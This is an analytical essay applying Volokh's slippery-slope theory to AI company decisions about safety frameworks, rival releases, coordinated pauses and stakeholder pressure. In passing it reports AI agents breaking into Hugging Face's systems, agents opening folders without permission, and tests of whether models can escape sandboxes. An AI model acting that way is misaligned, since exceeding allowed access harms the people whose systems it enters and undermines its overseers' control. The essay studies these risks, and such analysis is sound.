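Comparison can also make a safeguard look better than it is. In OpenAI's test of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra let through about a fifth as many requests as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is more capable of cyberattacks. Even with the same number of attempts, total harm would be higher with Astra if each successful misuse did more than about five times as much harm as one of Sol.

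A release doesn't have to use its full allowance, and some are safer than their predecessors. The calculation describes what the rule permits, which may be much worse than what happens.

### What the safety frameworks compare

OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's current one, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), mostly define their danger thresholds relative to fixed points in the past.

| Capability | Point of comparison |
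|---|---|
| OpenAI: helping a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon (High) | The tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI: speeding up its own researchers (High) | Those researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI: AI that improves itself (Critical, by one of two measures) | The pace of progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic: replacing scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
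| Anthropic: greatly accelerating AI research (one of two measures) | Expected progress, and the fastest sustained progress it has observed, without much help from AI |

Anthropic's last measure is whether progress has doubled in speed. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the speed, two years of such progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain.

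If the speed of progress rose by 50% every year, Anthropic would never see a doubling by comparing each year with the last. Compared with the fixed starting point, the speed would be 2.25 times as high after two years, which is past the threshold.

The companies also use previous models to decide what to examine. Anthropic publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Because it compares the new model with the last ones it analysed, not necessarily the last one it released, small gains can't build up indefinitely without a new analysis. If "significantly" meant 25% and each release were 10% more capable than the one before, the third would trigger an analysis. Later models would then be compared with that one.

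Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models, even if none is much better than the last. For each type of threat, the report has to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. This makes gradual drift harder to miss if the estimates are good.

Fixed limits do less to constrain autonomy. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no separate threshold for long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The company moved long-range autonomy from its list of tracked risks to a list for further research and left safeguard milestones for later. A model rated High or Critical in another area does need a report on safeguards against misalignment. But a manager deciding whether an agent may work alone for eight hours instead of four may have only the old setting to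 compare the new one with.

A company can also move a fixed threshold, and a rewrite can tighten the rules or loosen them. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research after readers found the wording unclear, and said that the change made no significant difference to the policy. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead when the company was rewriting its own framework in August. This shows how much extra computing strict rules can require just when they start to matter.

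OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could change as confidence in safety methods increases and as people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, and the first test would be how well people can monitor a model. Raising a limit may be reasonable if monitoring has improved, but if confidence has increased only because there were no accidents under the old limit, developers are again using past launches as the standard for the next one.

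### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 runs without an incident. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. The rate may well be much lower, but the record is also consistent with about 3,000 failures in the next million runs. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 runs without an incident.

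Even this bound holds only if future runs resemble past ones. Suppose each of the 1,000 runs consisted of ten actions. That makes 10,000 actions without a failure and an upper bound of about 0.03% per action. If the company now lets the agent take 1,000 actions per run, a failure rate at that bound would mean a 26% chance of at least one failure per run, even though the agent is no less reliable per action than before.

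Removing human approval also changes the setting. Suppose the agent attempts something harmful in 1% of runs and people stop nine out of ten of these attempts. Only 0.1% of runs then end in harm, so the company has a 37% chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 runs. Without approvals, it should expect harm in about ten of every 1,000 runs. The difference would be smaller if people caught as few dangerous commands as the testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment did.

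OpenAI acknowledges some of these limits in its framework. It treats past deployments as an important source of information about existing risks, but accepts that safeguards may be needed against kinds of severe harm that have never occurred. It also regards any single test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. Even an unchanged model can therefore become more dangerous after its release.

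A launch's record also depends on what counts as an incident. Suppose that in 20 of the 1,000 runs, the agent opened a folder without permission but did no damage. Counting only damage gives a perfect record, while counting broken limits gives a failure rate of 2%. Someone who counts only damage may come to think the limit is too strict. This is usually called normalisation of deviance, where people stop treating a departure from the rules as a warning because nothing bad has followed from it yet.

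One remedy is to test safeguards directly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sealed environments alone to contain highly capable models. It now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its research systems. These tests check whether the barriers hold against current models, which can't be inferred from years of running weaker models without incident.

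### Who judges the first launch

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a first step that did have measurable results. Volokh calls this the erroneous evaluation slippery slope. For example, crime falls after a new gun law takes effect, perhaps because the population is ageing. Voters credit the law and support a stricter one.

AI companies have a better way to avoid this mistake than most legislatures do, because they can give a new version to a random half of their customers and compare the two groups. If complaints fall equally in both groups, the new version didn't cause the drop.

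Random assignment doesn't help with harms that nobody measures. Volokh warns that a policy's benefits may be quick and easy to count, while its harms are spread thinly over people who may not know they are affected. A company will know within a week if its agent saves users an hour a day, but it may take months to find out that the agent also copies confidential data into the wrong place, or it may never find out. The people whose data the agent copied may not be customers.

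The people judging the results may be biased as well. Most new laws have influential backers who want their predictions to come true, and so do most new products. Volokh suggests that opponents of a later step B insist on a sound method of evaluation while the first step A is still under discussion, because they have more bargaining power then. A head of safety has that power while the product team needs their support for a trial, but may lose it once the trial has pleased customers.

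OpenAI's framework partly follows this advice. The company decides in advance which scores on its automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a danger threshold. Its advisers then weigh the model's scores alongside other evidence, so they could still explain away an inconvenient result.

Anthropic's Risk Reports have to discuss its decisions to use certain models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still seem reasonable given new information. But the company's own experts draft the reports, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve them. Outside review is required only when a report both covers models that have crossed the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic,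 which deals with Volokh's worry about biased judges, but only in the cases they review.

This mechanism applies to companies almost unchanged, because it requires only that the people who decide on B rely on a flawed account of A. It doesn't require voters or a majority.

### When experience should count

A change of mind after A is not always a mistake. Volokh gives the example of people who oppose a broad market in human organs but come to accept it after seeing a limited one work well. Some people may call this learning and others desensitisation.

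Experience can be very informative. Suppose a manager thinks an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If the agent then completes 1,000 runs without a failure, the manager should be almost certain that the rate is 1 in 10,000, because such a record is more than 20,000 times as likely at that rate. It would be unreasonable not to trust the agent more than before.

The same record provides very little evidence for distinguishing between lower failure rates. If the two possible rates were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the clean runs would raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to 52%. It would take about 33,000 clean runs to raise it to 95%. A trial may therefore justify a wider release of an agent whose failures are merely annoying, but not of one that could do serious damage even if it failed only once in 10,000 runs.

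Volokh suggests two conditions for supporting A despite opposing B. The person should have some reason to doubt their own judgement of B, and they should be fairly confident that any evidence that would persuade their colleagues would persuade them too. An opponent of unattended agents could test the second condition before a trial by asking everyone on the launch committee how many clean runs, in what setting, would change their mind. If the head of product says 100 and the head of safety says 30,000, the trial is likely to persuade one of them long before the other.

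## Competitors' releases and the claim to equal treatment

A product manager who wants to launch something risky may only need to point out that a rival has already launched it, without relying on the company's own record. This argument, competitor parity, sounds like a demand for equal treatment, and such demands drive what Volokh calls equality slopes.

### School vouchers

Volokh imagines a state that pays only for public schools (0). It could also give parents vouchers for secular private schools (A), or for any private school, including religious ones (B). The voters split in the same proportions as in his marijuana example, but for different reasons.

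| Ranking, from best to worst | Attitude | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, A, B | As few vouchers as possible | 10% |
| 0, B, A | No vouchers, but excluding religious schools would be worse than including them | 20% |
| A, 0, B | Secular schools only, and definitely not religious ones | 20% |
| A, B, 0 | Secular schools only, but religious ones are tolerable | 10% |
| B, 0, A | Vouchers for all private schools, or else for none | 10% |
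| B, A, 0 | As many vouchers as possible | 30% |

At the start, only 50% of voters would support full school choice, but 60% would support vouchers for secular schools. Once those vouchers exist, 60% would also vote to include religious schools. The swing voters are the 20% who want no vouchers but dislike discrimination even more.

Most of these voters see nothing wrong with treating the two kinds of school differently, but the 30% who rank unequal treatment last are enough to cause the slope.

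Equality slopes may be steeper in court because judges must answer a real person who asks for the same treatment as someone else. A line that looks sensible in general can seem arbitrary when that person falls just on the wrong side of it.

Sometimes the constitution requires equal treatment. If a legislature bans picketing outside people's homes but exempts labour disputes, a court will probably strike down the whole ban. This can happen even if all the legislators had single-peaked preferences, because the judges who made the equality rule would accept a complete ban or no ban and object only to the version in between.

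### Who can demand equal treatment from a company

Something similar can happen between teams in the same company. Suppose the head of safety lets the coding team remove most of its agent's approval prompts, and the email team then asks for the same. The head of safety may think emails are riskier because nobody can take them back, but has to explain this to colleagues who feel the company is holding their product to a stricter standard. If the head of safety dislikes favouritism more than a second unattended agent, he or she will approve the request. This version of the equality slope applies to companies, although a manager can refuse without giving the kind of reasons a judge would have to give.

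The claim to equal treatment may also apply when a government decides which companies can release which models. American officials approved the partners who first received GPT-5.6 Sol. If they let one company widen access to such a model, a rival could ask for the same permission, and officials might find it hard to refuse.

A rival's release does not by itself give anyone a claim to equal treatment that a court must hear. It puts pressure on a more cautious company because that company may lose customers to the rival, researchers who want to work on the more capable system, and influence over the rest of the industry, including its safety standards.

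### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies have each developed a risky new capability and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release it or hold it back. If both hold it back, they have time to make it safer, and each gets a payoff of 4. The table shows one company's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds | Rival releases |
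|---|---|---|
| **Company holds** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company releases** | 3 | 2 |

The company would most like neither to release (outcome 0, with a payoff of 4), then both to release (outcome B, 2), and last the rival alone to release (outcome A, 0). The swing voters in the voucher example have the same ranking, and the company can have it without having to care about fairness.

If the rival holds with probability p, holding is worth 4p on average and releasing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The company therefore holds only if p is above two-thirds. For example, when p is 0.8, holding is worth 3.2 and releasing 2.8, but when p is 0.6, holding is worth 2.4 and releasing 2.6.

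Now suppose the rival starts a trial with ten partners. The trial takes no customers from the company, but it looks like preparation for a general release, so the company lowers its estimate from 0.8 to 0.6 and releases to everyone. The rival may have wanted only a trial, but holding back would now earn it nothing and a general release would earn it 2, so it releases too. Both companies end up with 2 instead of 4.

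This is a slippery slope in Volokh's sense, and in one respect it fits his definition better than a sequence inside one company does, because the people who take the later step are "others". The trial mattered only as a sign of what the rival would do next, since nobody's preferences changed and nobody learned anything about the product.

The result depends on how much a company gains by being the only one to release. Suppose that payoff is 5 instead of 3. Releasing then yields 1 more than holding if the rival holds, and 2 more if the rival releases. Each company therefore releases regardless of what it expects the other to do, even though both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it involves no slippery slope, because both companies would have released even without the trial.

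| Payoff to a company that releases alone | When it holds | Effect of lowering p from 0.8 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | If p is above 50% | None: it still holds |
| 3 | If p is above 67% | It releases instead of holding |
| 5 | Never | None: it releases anyway |

Someone who says that competition makes a release inevitable is describing the bottom row, so they can't also argue that a rival's small trial caused the release.

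A company risks less by waiting if it can quickly copy a rival. If holding while the rival releases is worth 1 instead of 0, the company needs only a 50% chance that the rival will hold, so it would still hold at 60%. Having more rivals, however, makes holding riskier. If a single release removes the benefit of waiting, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 73% with three rivals and 66% with four. Adding the fourth rival would therefore lead the company to release, even though each rival is very likely to hold.

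### Which game AI companies are playing

These games are hard to tell apart from the outside. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says that tens of thousands of people signed and no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would. A company with little trust in its rivals would do the same in the first game. But in a prisoner's dilemma, companies would have ignored the letter even if they had trusted each other completely.

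A company's willingness to join a binding agreement doesn't settle the matter either, since in both games a company does better if both hold back than if both release. It would be better evidence if a company held back without a binding agreement when it was sure its rivals would too. Anthropic has promised to do roughly this if it is ever far enough ahead.

### How safety frameworks treat rivals

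In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", apparently meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

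These conditions rule out simply copying a careless rival, but they still allow a slippery slope. Suppose 100 people want to use AI for a cyberattack, and each will use any model that helps. Fifty of them can get past the rival's safeguards. Only 10 can get past OpenAI's, and all 10 could also have succeeded with the rival's model, so 50 attacks succeed in total.

If OpenAI loosens its safeguards so that 40 of the same 50 people get through, the total is still 50, so overall risk hasn't increased. OpenAI is also still stricter than the rival. But the rival now has less reason to improve. Previously, it could have prevented 40 attacks by letting through only 10 people. Now that would prevent only 10, because 30 of the people it turned away could turn to OpenAI. Each company can truthfully say that its own safeguards make little difference, partly because of what the other has done.

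Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy went further. The earlier policy had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. In the new version, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the others would set the pace, and the more careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

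So Anthropic changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, much like the company in the game. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also gave other reasons in its announcement: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could achieve some of the strictest security measures alone.

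The new policy makes three commitments that depend on rivals. The first two concern models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
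| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic hasn't promised to delay if it is level with two competitors, one careful and one careless. Competitive pressure is likely to be greatest in this situation. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this commits it only to considering a pause.

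GovAI noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any of its existing protections, but described its own first reaction as "rather negative". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises with the change. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the new policy, considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

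The argument about competition may be sound, but a company that wanted to keep selling its models for other reasons could give the same explanation. Anthropic's conduct when it has a clear lead would be better evidence of its motives. If it then delays a profitable model, as it has promised, it will be hard to argue that it dropped its earlier pledge only for money.

Copying rivals can also make companies stricter. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. It had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which one company's careful step leads others to take their own. The timing is consistent with that, though both companies may have planned their frameworks independently.

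### Evidence from inside the companies

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that competition can weaken the people who apply a framework even when the framework stays the same. All four companies had visible structures for responsible AI, but the people in them often had only advisory roles, and they had less time to review products as competition grew.

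Frimpong worked alone, using public documents and press reports but no interviews or internal records. The study deliberately covered companies that faced strong competition and had been through public disputes about AI, so it can't compare them with companies under less pressure. Microsoft had less visible conflict, but Frimpong took this case as a sign that even mature structures remain under strain. The study therefore can't establish that competition weakened the reviews. It does suggest something to measure, such as whether a company's reviews get shorter in the weeks after a rival's launch.

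Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and that people died as a result. By contrast, scientists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering at the 1975 Asilomar conference, when far less money was at stake.

### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the dangers of AI worse. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he proposed that companies first give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic would do unilaterally. Companies in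 democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on progress, with help from governments where necessary. The last and hardest step would be agreement with authoritarian governments.

Miller (2026) reported in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. On that view, companies would cooperate on access while still competing on research. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, applying the argument about rivals to countries.

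Critics focused on who was making the request. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an uncontrolled race was dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that strict rules would burden new companies far more than established ones.

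We can't tell from the two-company game who is right, because it doesn't specify where the payoff of 4 comes from. The companies might do better by holding back because they avoid a disaster, or because they can charge more for old products while customers wait for new ones. They would sincerely want an agreement in either case, but customers would benefit from it in the first case and pay higher prices in the second.

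### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law is designed to prevent the second kind. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead warns that an agreement to stop developing and releasing AI models could look like a limit on output.

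Even if a court considered the reasons, it might not accept safety as one. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and fall on people who never bought the product.

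The risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this proposal, and Felstead assesses the legal risks of each.

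| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Formal agreement | Developers commit to pause under set conditions | High: courts may condemn it automatically |
| Shared auditor | One auditor, under a contract with each developer | Lower, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
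| Legal requirement | The law | Largely disappears |

A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damage it caused. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal officials did not. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against an agreement that would probably survive in court.

Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but supports a narrow one with conditions that would prevent ordinary collusion. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Europe has no obvious body that companies could ask for a waiver, so an American one might not be enough. A law that covered every developer would avoid the problem and bind companies that refused to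 cooperate. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Until there is such a law, companies can damage trust more easily than they can build it. A company can start a trial that makes its rivals nervous without anyone's permission. To reassure them, it might have to promise to hold back, let them check, and accept a penalty for cheating, but these terms would help to prove an illegal agreement.

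Outside evaluators may offer a partial way around this, because each company can decide on its own to admit them and let them publish their findings. In the game, such reports would only have to raise p from 0.6 to 0.7 for the company to hold. But Amodei proposed that evaluators examine safety practices, incidents and model training, and a rival deciding whether to hold back would also want to know when the company planned to launch.

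## Customers, staff and investors in the place of voters

A company depends on its customers, staff and investors, so they can push it from A to B, as rivals can. A first release can change who these people are. Volokh's political-power slope describes a similar change in an electorate.

### How a law changes the electorate

In Volokh's handgun example, A is a law that makes new buyers take slow and costly safety classes, and B is a total ban. Many existing owners may support A because it looks reasonable and doesn't affect them. But as some die or move away, the people who replace them are less likely to own guns.

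| Group | Opposed to a ban | Share of the public before A | Share of the public after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun owners | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Non-owners | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| **Total opposition** | | **52.5%** | **47%** |

Each total weights the two groups by size, so a majority supports the ban once owners make up less than about 45% of the public.

Volokh chose a wide gap between the groups and a large change in their sizes. He adds that a narrower gap might be enough if owners feel more strongly than non-owners and give more money to their cause.

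A law can also create new supporters. Parents who receive a $4,000 school voucher have a reason to ask for a larger one. Volokh argues in *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* that the reverse can happen too. If a government limits a benefit to poor people, fewer voters have a stake in it, and further cuts become easier. Similarly, a company that restricts a capability to a few vetted customers would face fewer complaints if it later withdrew the capability altogether.

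### Customers and their spending

Companies don't count customers equally. One that spends $10 million a year matters more than a thousand that spend $10 each.

Suppose a company sells an agent that asks for approval before it acts. Law firms spend a total of $50 million a year on it, and so do software firms. Customers who want to keep the approvals account for 80% of the law firms' spending and 25% of the software firms' spending, which together make up 52.5% of the company's revenue. The company then lets software firms turn some approvals off (A). This attracts more software firms, raising their total spending to $75 million, or 60% of revenue. The share of revenue from customers who want the approvals falls to 47%, although no customer has left or changed its mind. The whole process could take a few months.

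But companies don't hold a vote, so falling below 50% has no special importance. How much money the company would lose from each choice matters more. Suppose it would lose a fifth of the law firms' spending if it removed the remaining approvals (B), and a fifth of the software firms' spending if it kept them. Before A, either choice would cost $10 million. After A, keeping the approvals would cost $15 million, while removing them would still cost $10 million.

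The corporate version of the political-power slope would therefore be that A makes the company depend more on people who want B. The pressure toward B is weaker when the company can avoid choosing for everyone. A handgun ban applies to everyone, but a company can give an agent a setting that lets each customer decide. The pressure is stronger when one decision has to serve every customer, such as which requests a model refuses.

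A few customers can have a lot of influence. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $1.1 billion, and many of its large clients had no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Those two may matter less now, because the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Moran's (2026) *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

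### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Exit hurts the organisation but doesn't show what went wrong. People who complain can explain the problem, but they are easier to ignore.

Open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Some developers may have switched because they wanted fewer restrictions. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so they may only have wanted to save money. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel, so it had less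 reason to worry about the shift in traffic.

Customers can push companies to give AI more autonomy or less. Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its requests, and many would presumably have preferred not to see them. But a law firm whose agent emails a confidential draft to the other side may well cancel its subscription. Anthropic told investors that its brand and business could suffer if it failed to manage safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

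Demand for new models is easier to show than demand for model autonomy. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. This gives the company a strong reason to keep releasing models, but customers may want better answers without wanting to supervise the models less.

The American government can do more than an ordinary customer. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use. In February, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Department of Defense designated it a supply-chain risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic warned that the government's attitude could also affect its relationships with commercial customers. A private company that disliked Anthropic's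 terms could have taken its business elsewhere, but it could not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### Staff who stay and staff who go

Staff have influence in proportion to how hard they are to replace. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and annual revenue of $6.6 million per employee. Most resignations would cost the company far less than that average, but losing a few leading researchers could cost it far more.

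In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Amodei published his essay with almost the same title. The letter may have influenced him, or shown him that staff would support a position he already held.

Researcher Jacob Coxon used both exit and voice when he left Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed with him and put the risk that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at over 10%.

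Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality may leave first, which deprives the organisation of its best critics. In an AI company, this can produce a political-power slope. Suppose ten researchers advise the chief executive on whether an agent should work unattended, with six against and four in favour. The company starts a trial, three opponents resign over it, and three supporters of the trial replace them. The group now favours unattended work by seven to three, though nobody has changed their mind.

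This is close to Volokh's model, in which a decision can change the electorate by making people move in or out. The change in staff matters only if the chief executive listens to the researchers. If so, a resignation on principle can make B more likely, unless the publicity or the loss of skill discourages the company enough to outweigh that effect. The reverse is also possible, since a company that cancels a release may attract cautious researchers and lose impatient ones.

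Anthropic's employees also hold a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that chooses most of the board.

Owning ordinary shares has two opposing effects on employees. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, employees other than the founders could immediately sell up to 10% of their holdings, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Someone who has just become rich can more easily afford to resign, but the other 90% gives them a reason to want the company to keep growing.

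### Investors with and without votes

Shareholders are the closest thing a company has to voters, and a company can change who they are by selling new shares. Suppose founders who oppose B own 60 of a company's 100 shares, and investors who favour B own the other 40. To pay for A, the company sells 40 new shares to more investors who favour B. The founders' 60 shares now carry only 43% of the votes. The investors can't vote on the release, but they can elect directors who will appoint a chief executive willing to go ahead with it. The political-power model therefore applies with little change to a company with ordinary voting shares.

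For now, other shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders on general matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a structure in which the seven founders jointly control one share with 50.1% of the votes on these matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. Any four founders can decide how to use it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. If fewer than three founders remain in the arrangement for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

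Investors who can't win a vote can still sell their shares. Selling can lower the share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but it had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing power. If its revenue doesn't grow fast enough to cover these payments, it will need investors again.

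Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. It also warned that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Such warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told of these risks.

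thezvi thought the company was playing down its willingness to pay for safety, and noted that it planned to slow down only if the whole industry did. But on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A long and expensive delay while rivals went ahead would be a good test of that promise. None of these documents shows an investor demanding a particular release.

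The sale may also have selected investors who already favour rapid progress, since people who object to Anthropic's plans can decline to buy. thezvi describes the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. David Hsu of the Wharton business school said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

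OpenAI has not published a prospectus. When it announced a confidential filing in June 2026, it said a listing might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026 so that OpenAI could focus on safety, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. By staying private, OpenAI avoids daily trading, but it still has investors and closed a $122 billion funding round in March.

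### People who are none of these

Someone who has never bought from a company, worked there or owned its shares can still lose their job or their private data because of an AI agent it made. They can't pressure the company by leaving, because they have no purchases, labor or investment to withdraw. They can complain, but the company loses nothing directly by ignoring them.

People a company doesn't depend on may be able to sue it. According to Moran, a coalition of advocacy groups has accused Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A lawsuit can force a company to respond, but the people suing may have to wait years for a result and prove that the company caused the harm.

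People who live near a planned data centre have more leverage because the company needs land, electricity and permits. Anthropic told investors that political opposition to data centres had "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions". This opposition can slow a company down, but it represents people affected by the building better than those affected by the AI models it runs.

Outsiders can also turn to government, where each adult citizen normally has one vote. In June, the Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. Government action thus led to the temporary loss of access that paying customers wanted.

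### How lobbying brings the slope back to the legislature

Companies can press governments too. Volokh gives the example of a country that legalises marijuana (A) but keeps the ban on advertising it. Legal sellers then have profits to spend on campaigns, employees who share their interests, and customers they can organise. The sellers may persuade the legislature to allow advertising (B), which it would have refused without a legal industry lobbying for it.

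An AI company could do the same. Suppose it sells hospitals a system that drafts prescriptions for doctors to sign (A), and the law requires the signature. The company uses its income to campaign for a law that would let the system prescribe by itself (B). Hospitals that want to save money and patients who are tired of waiting join the campaign. Legislators who answer to voters and depend on donors now decide on B, as Volokh assumed, so his mechanism applies unchanged. The only difference is that a company took the first step, possibly without a new law.

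Companies often have an advantage in such campaigns because their gains are concentrated. If a law is worth $200 million to one company and costs 100 million people $5 each, the total loss is $500 million. The company could spend $100 million on lobbying and profit, while none of those people has a reason to spend more than $5 fighting the law.

A larger company may also want stricter laws. OpenAI (2026) lists the safety, security and accountability of frontier models among its policy priorities, along with AI infrastructure and energy. Strict rules may reduce danger, keep out smaller competitors, or both. Someone who worries about this slope therefore needs to ask which law the company would want after the first release, and whether it would have had the money or allies to get that law without the release.

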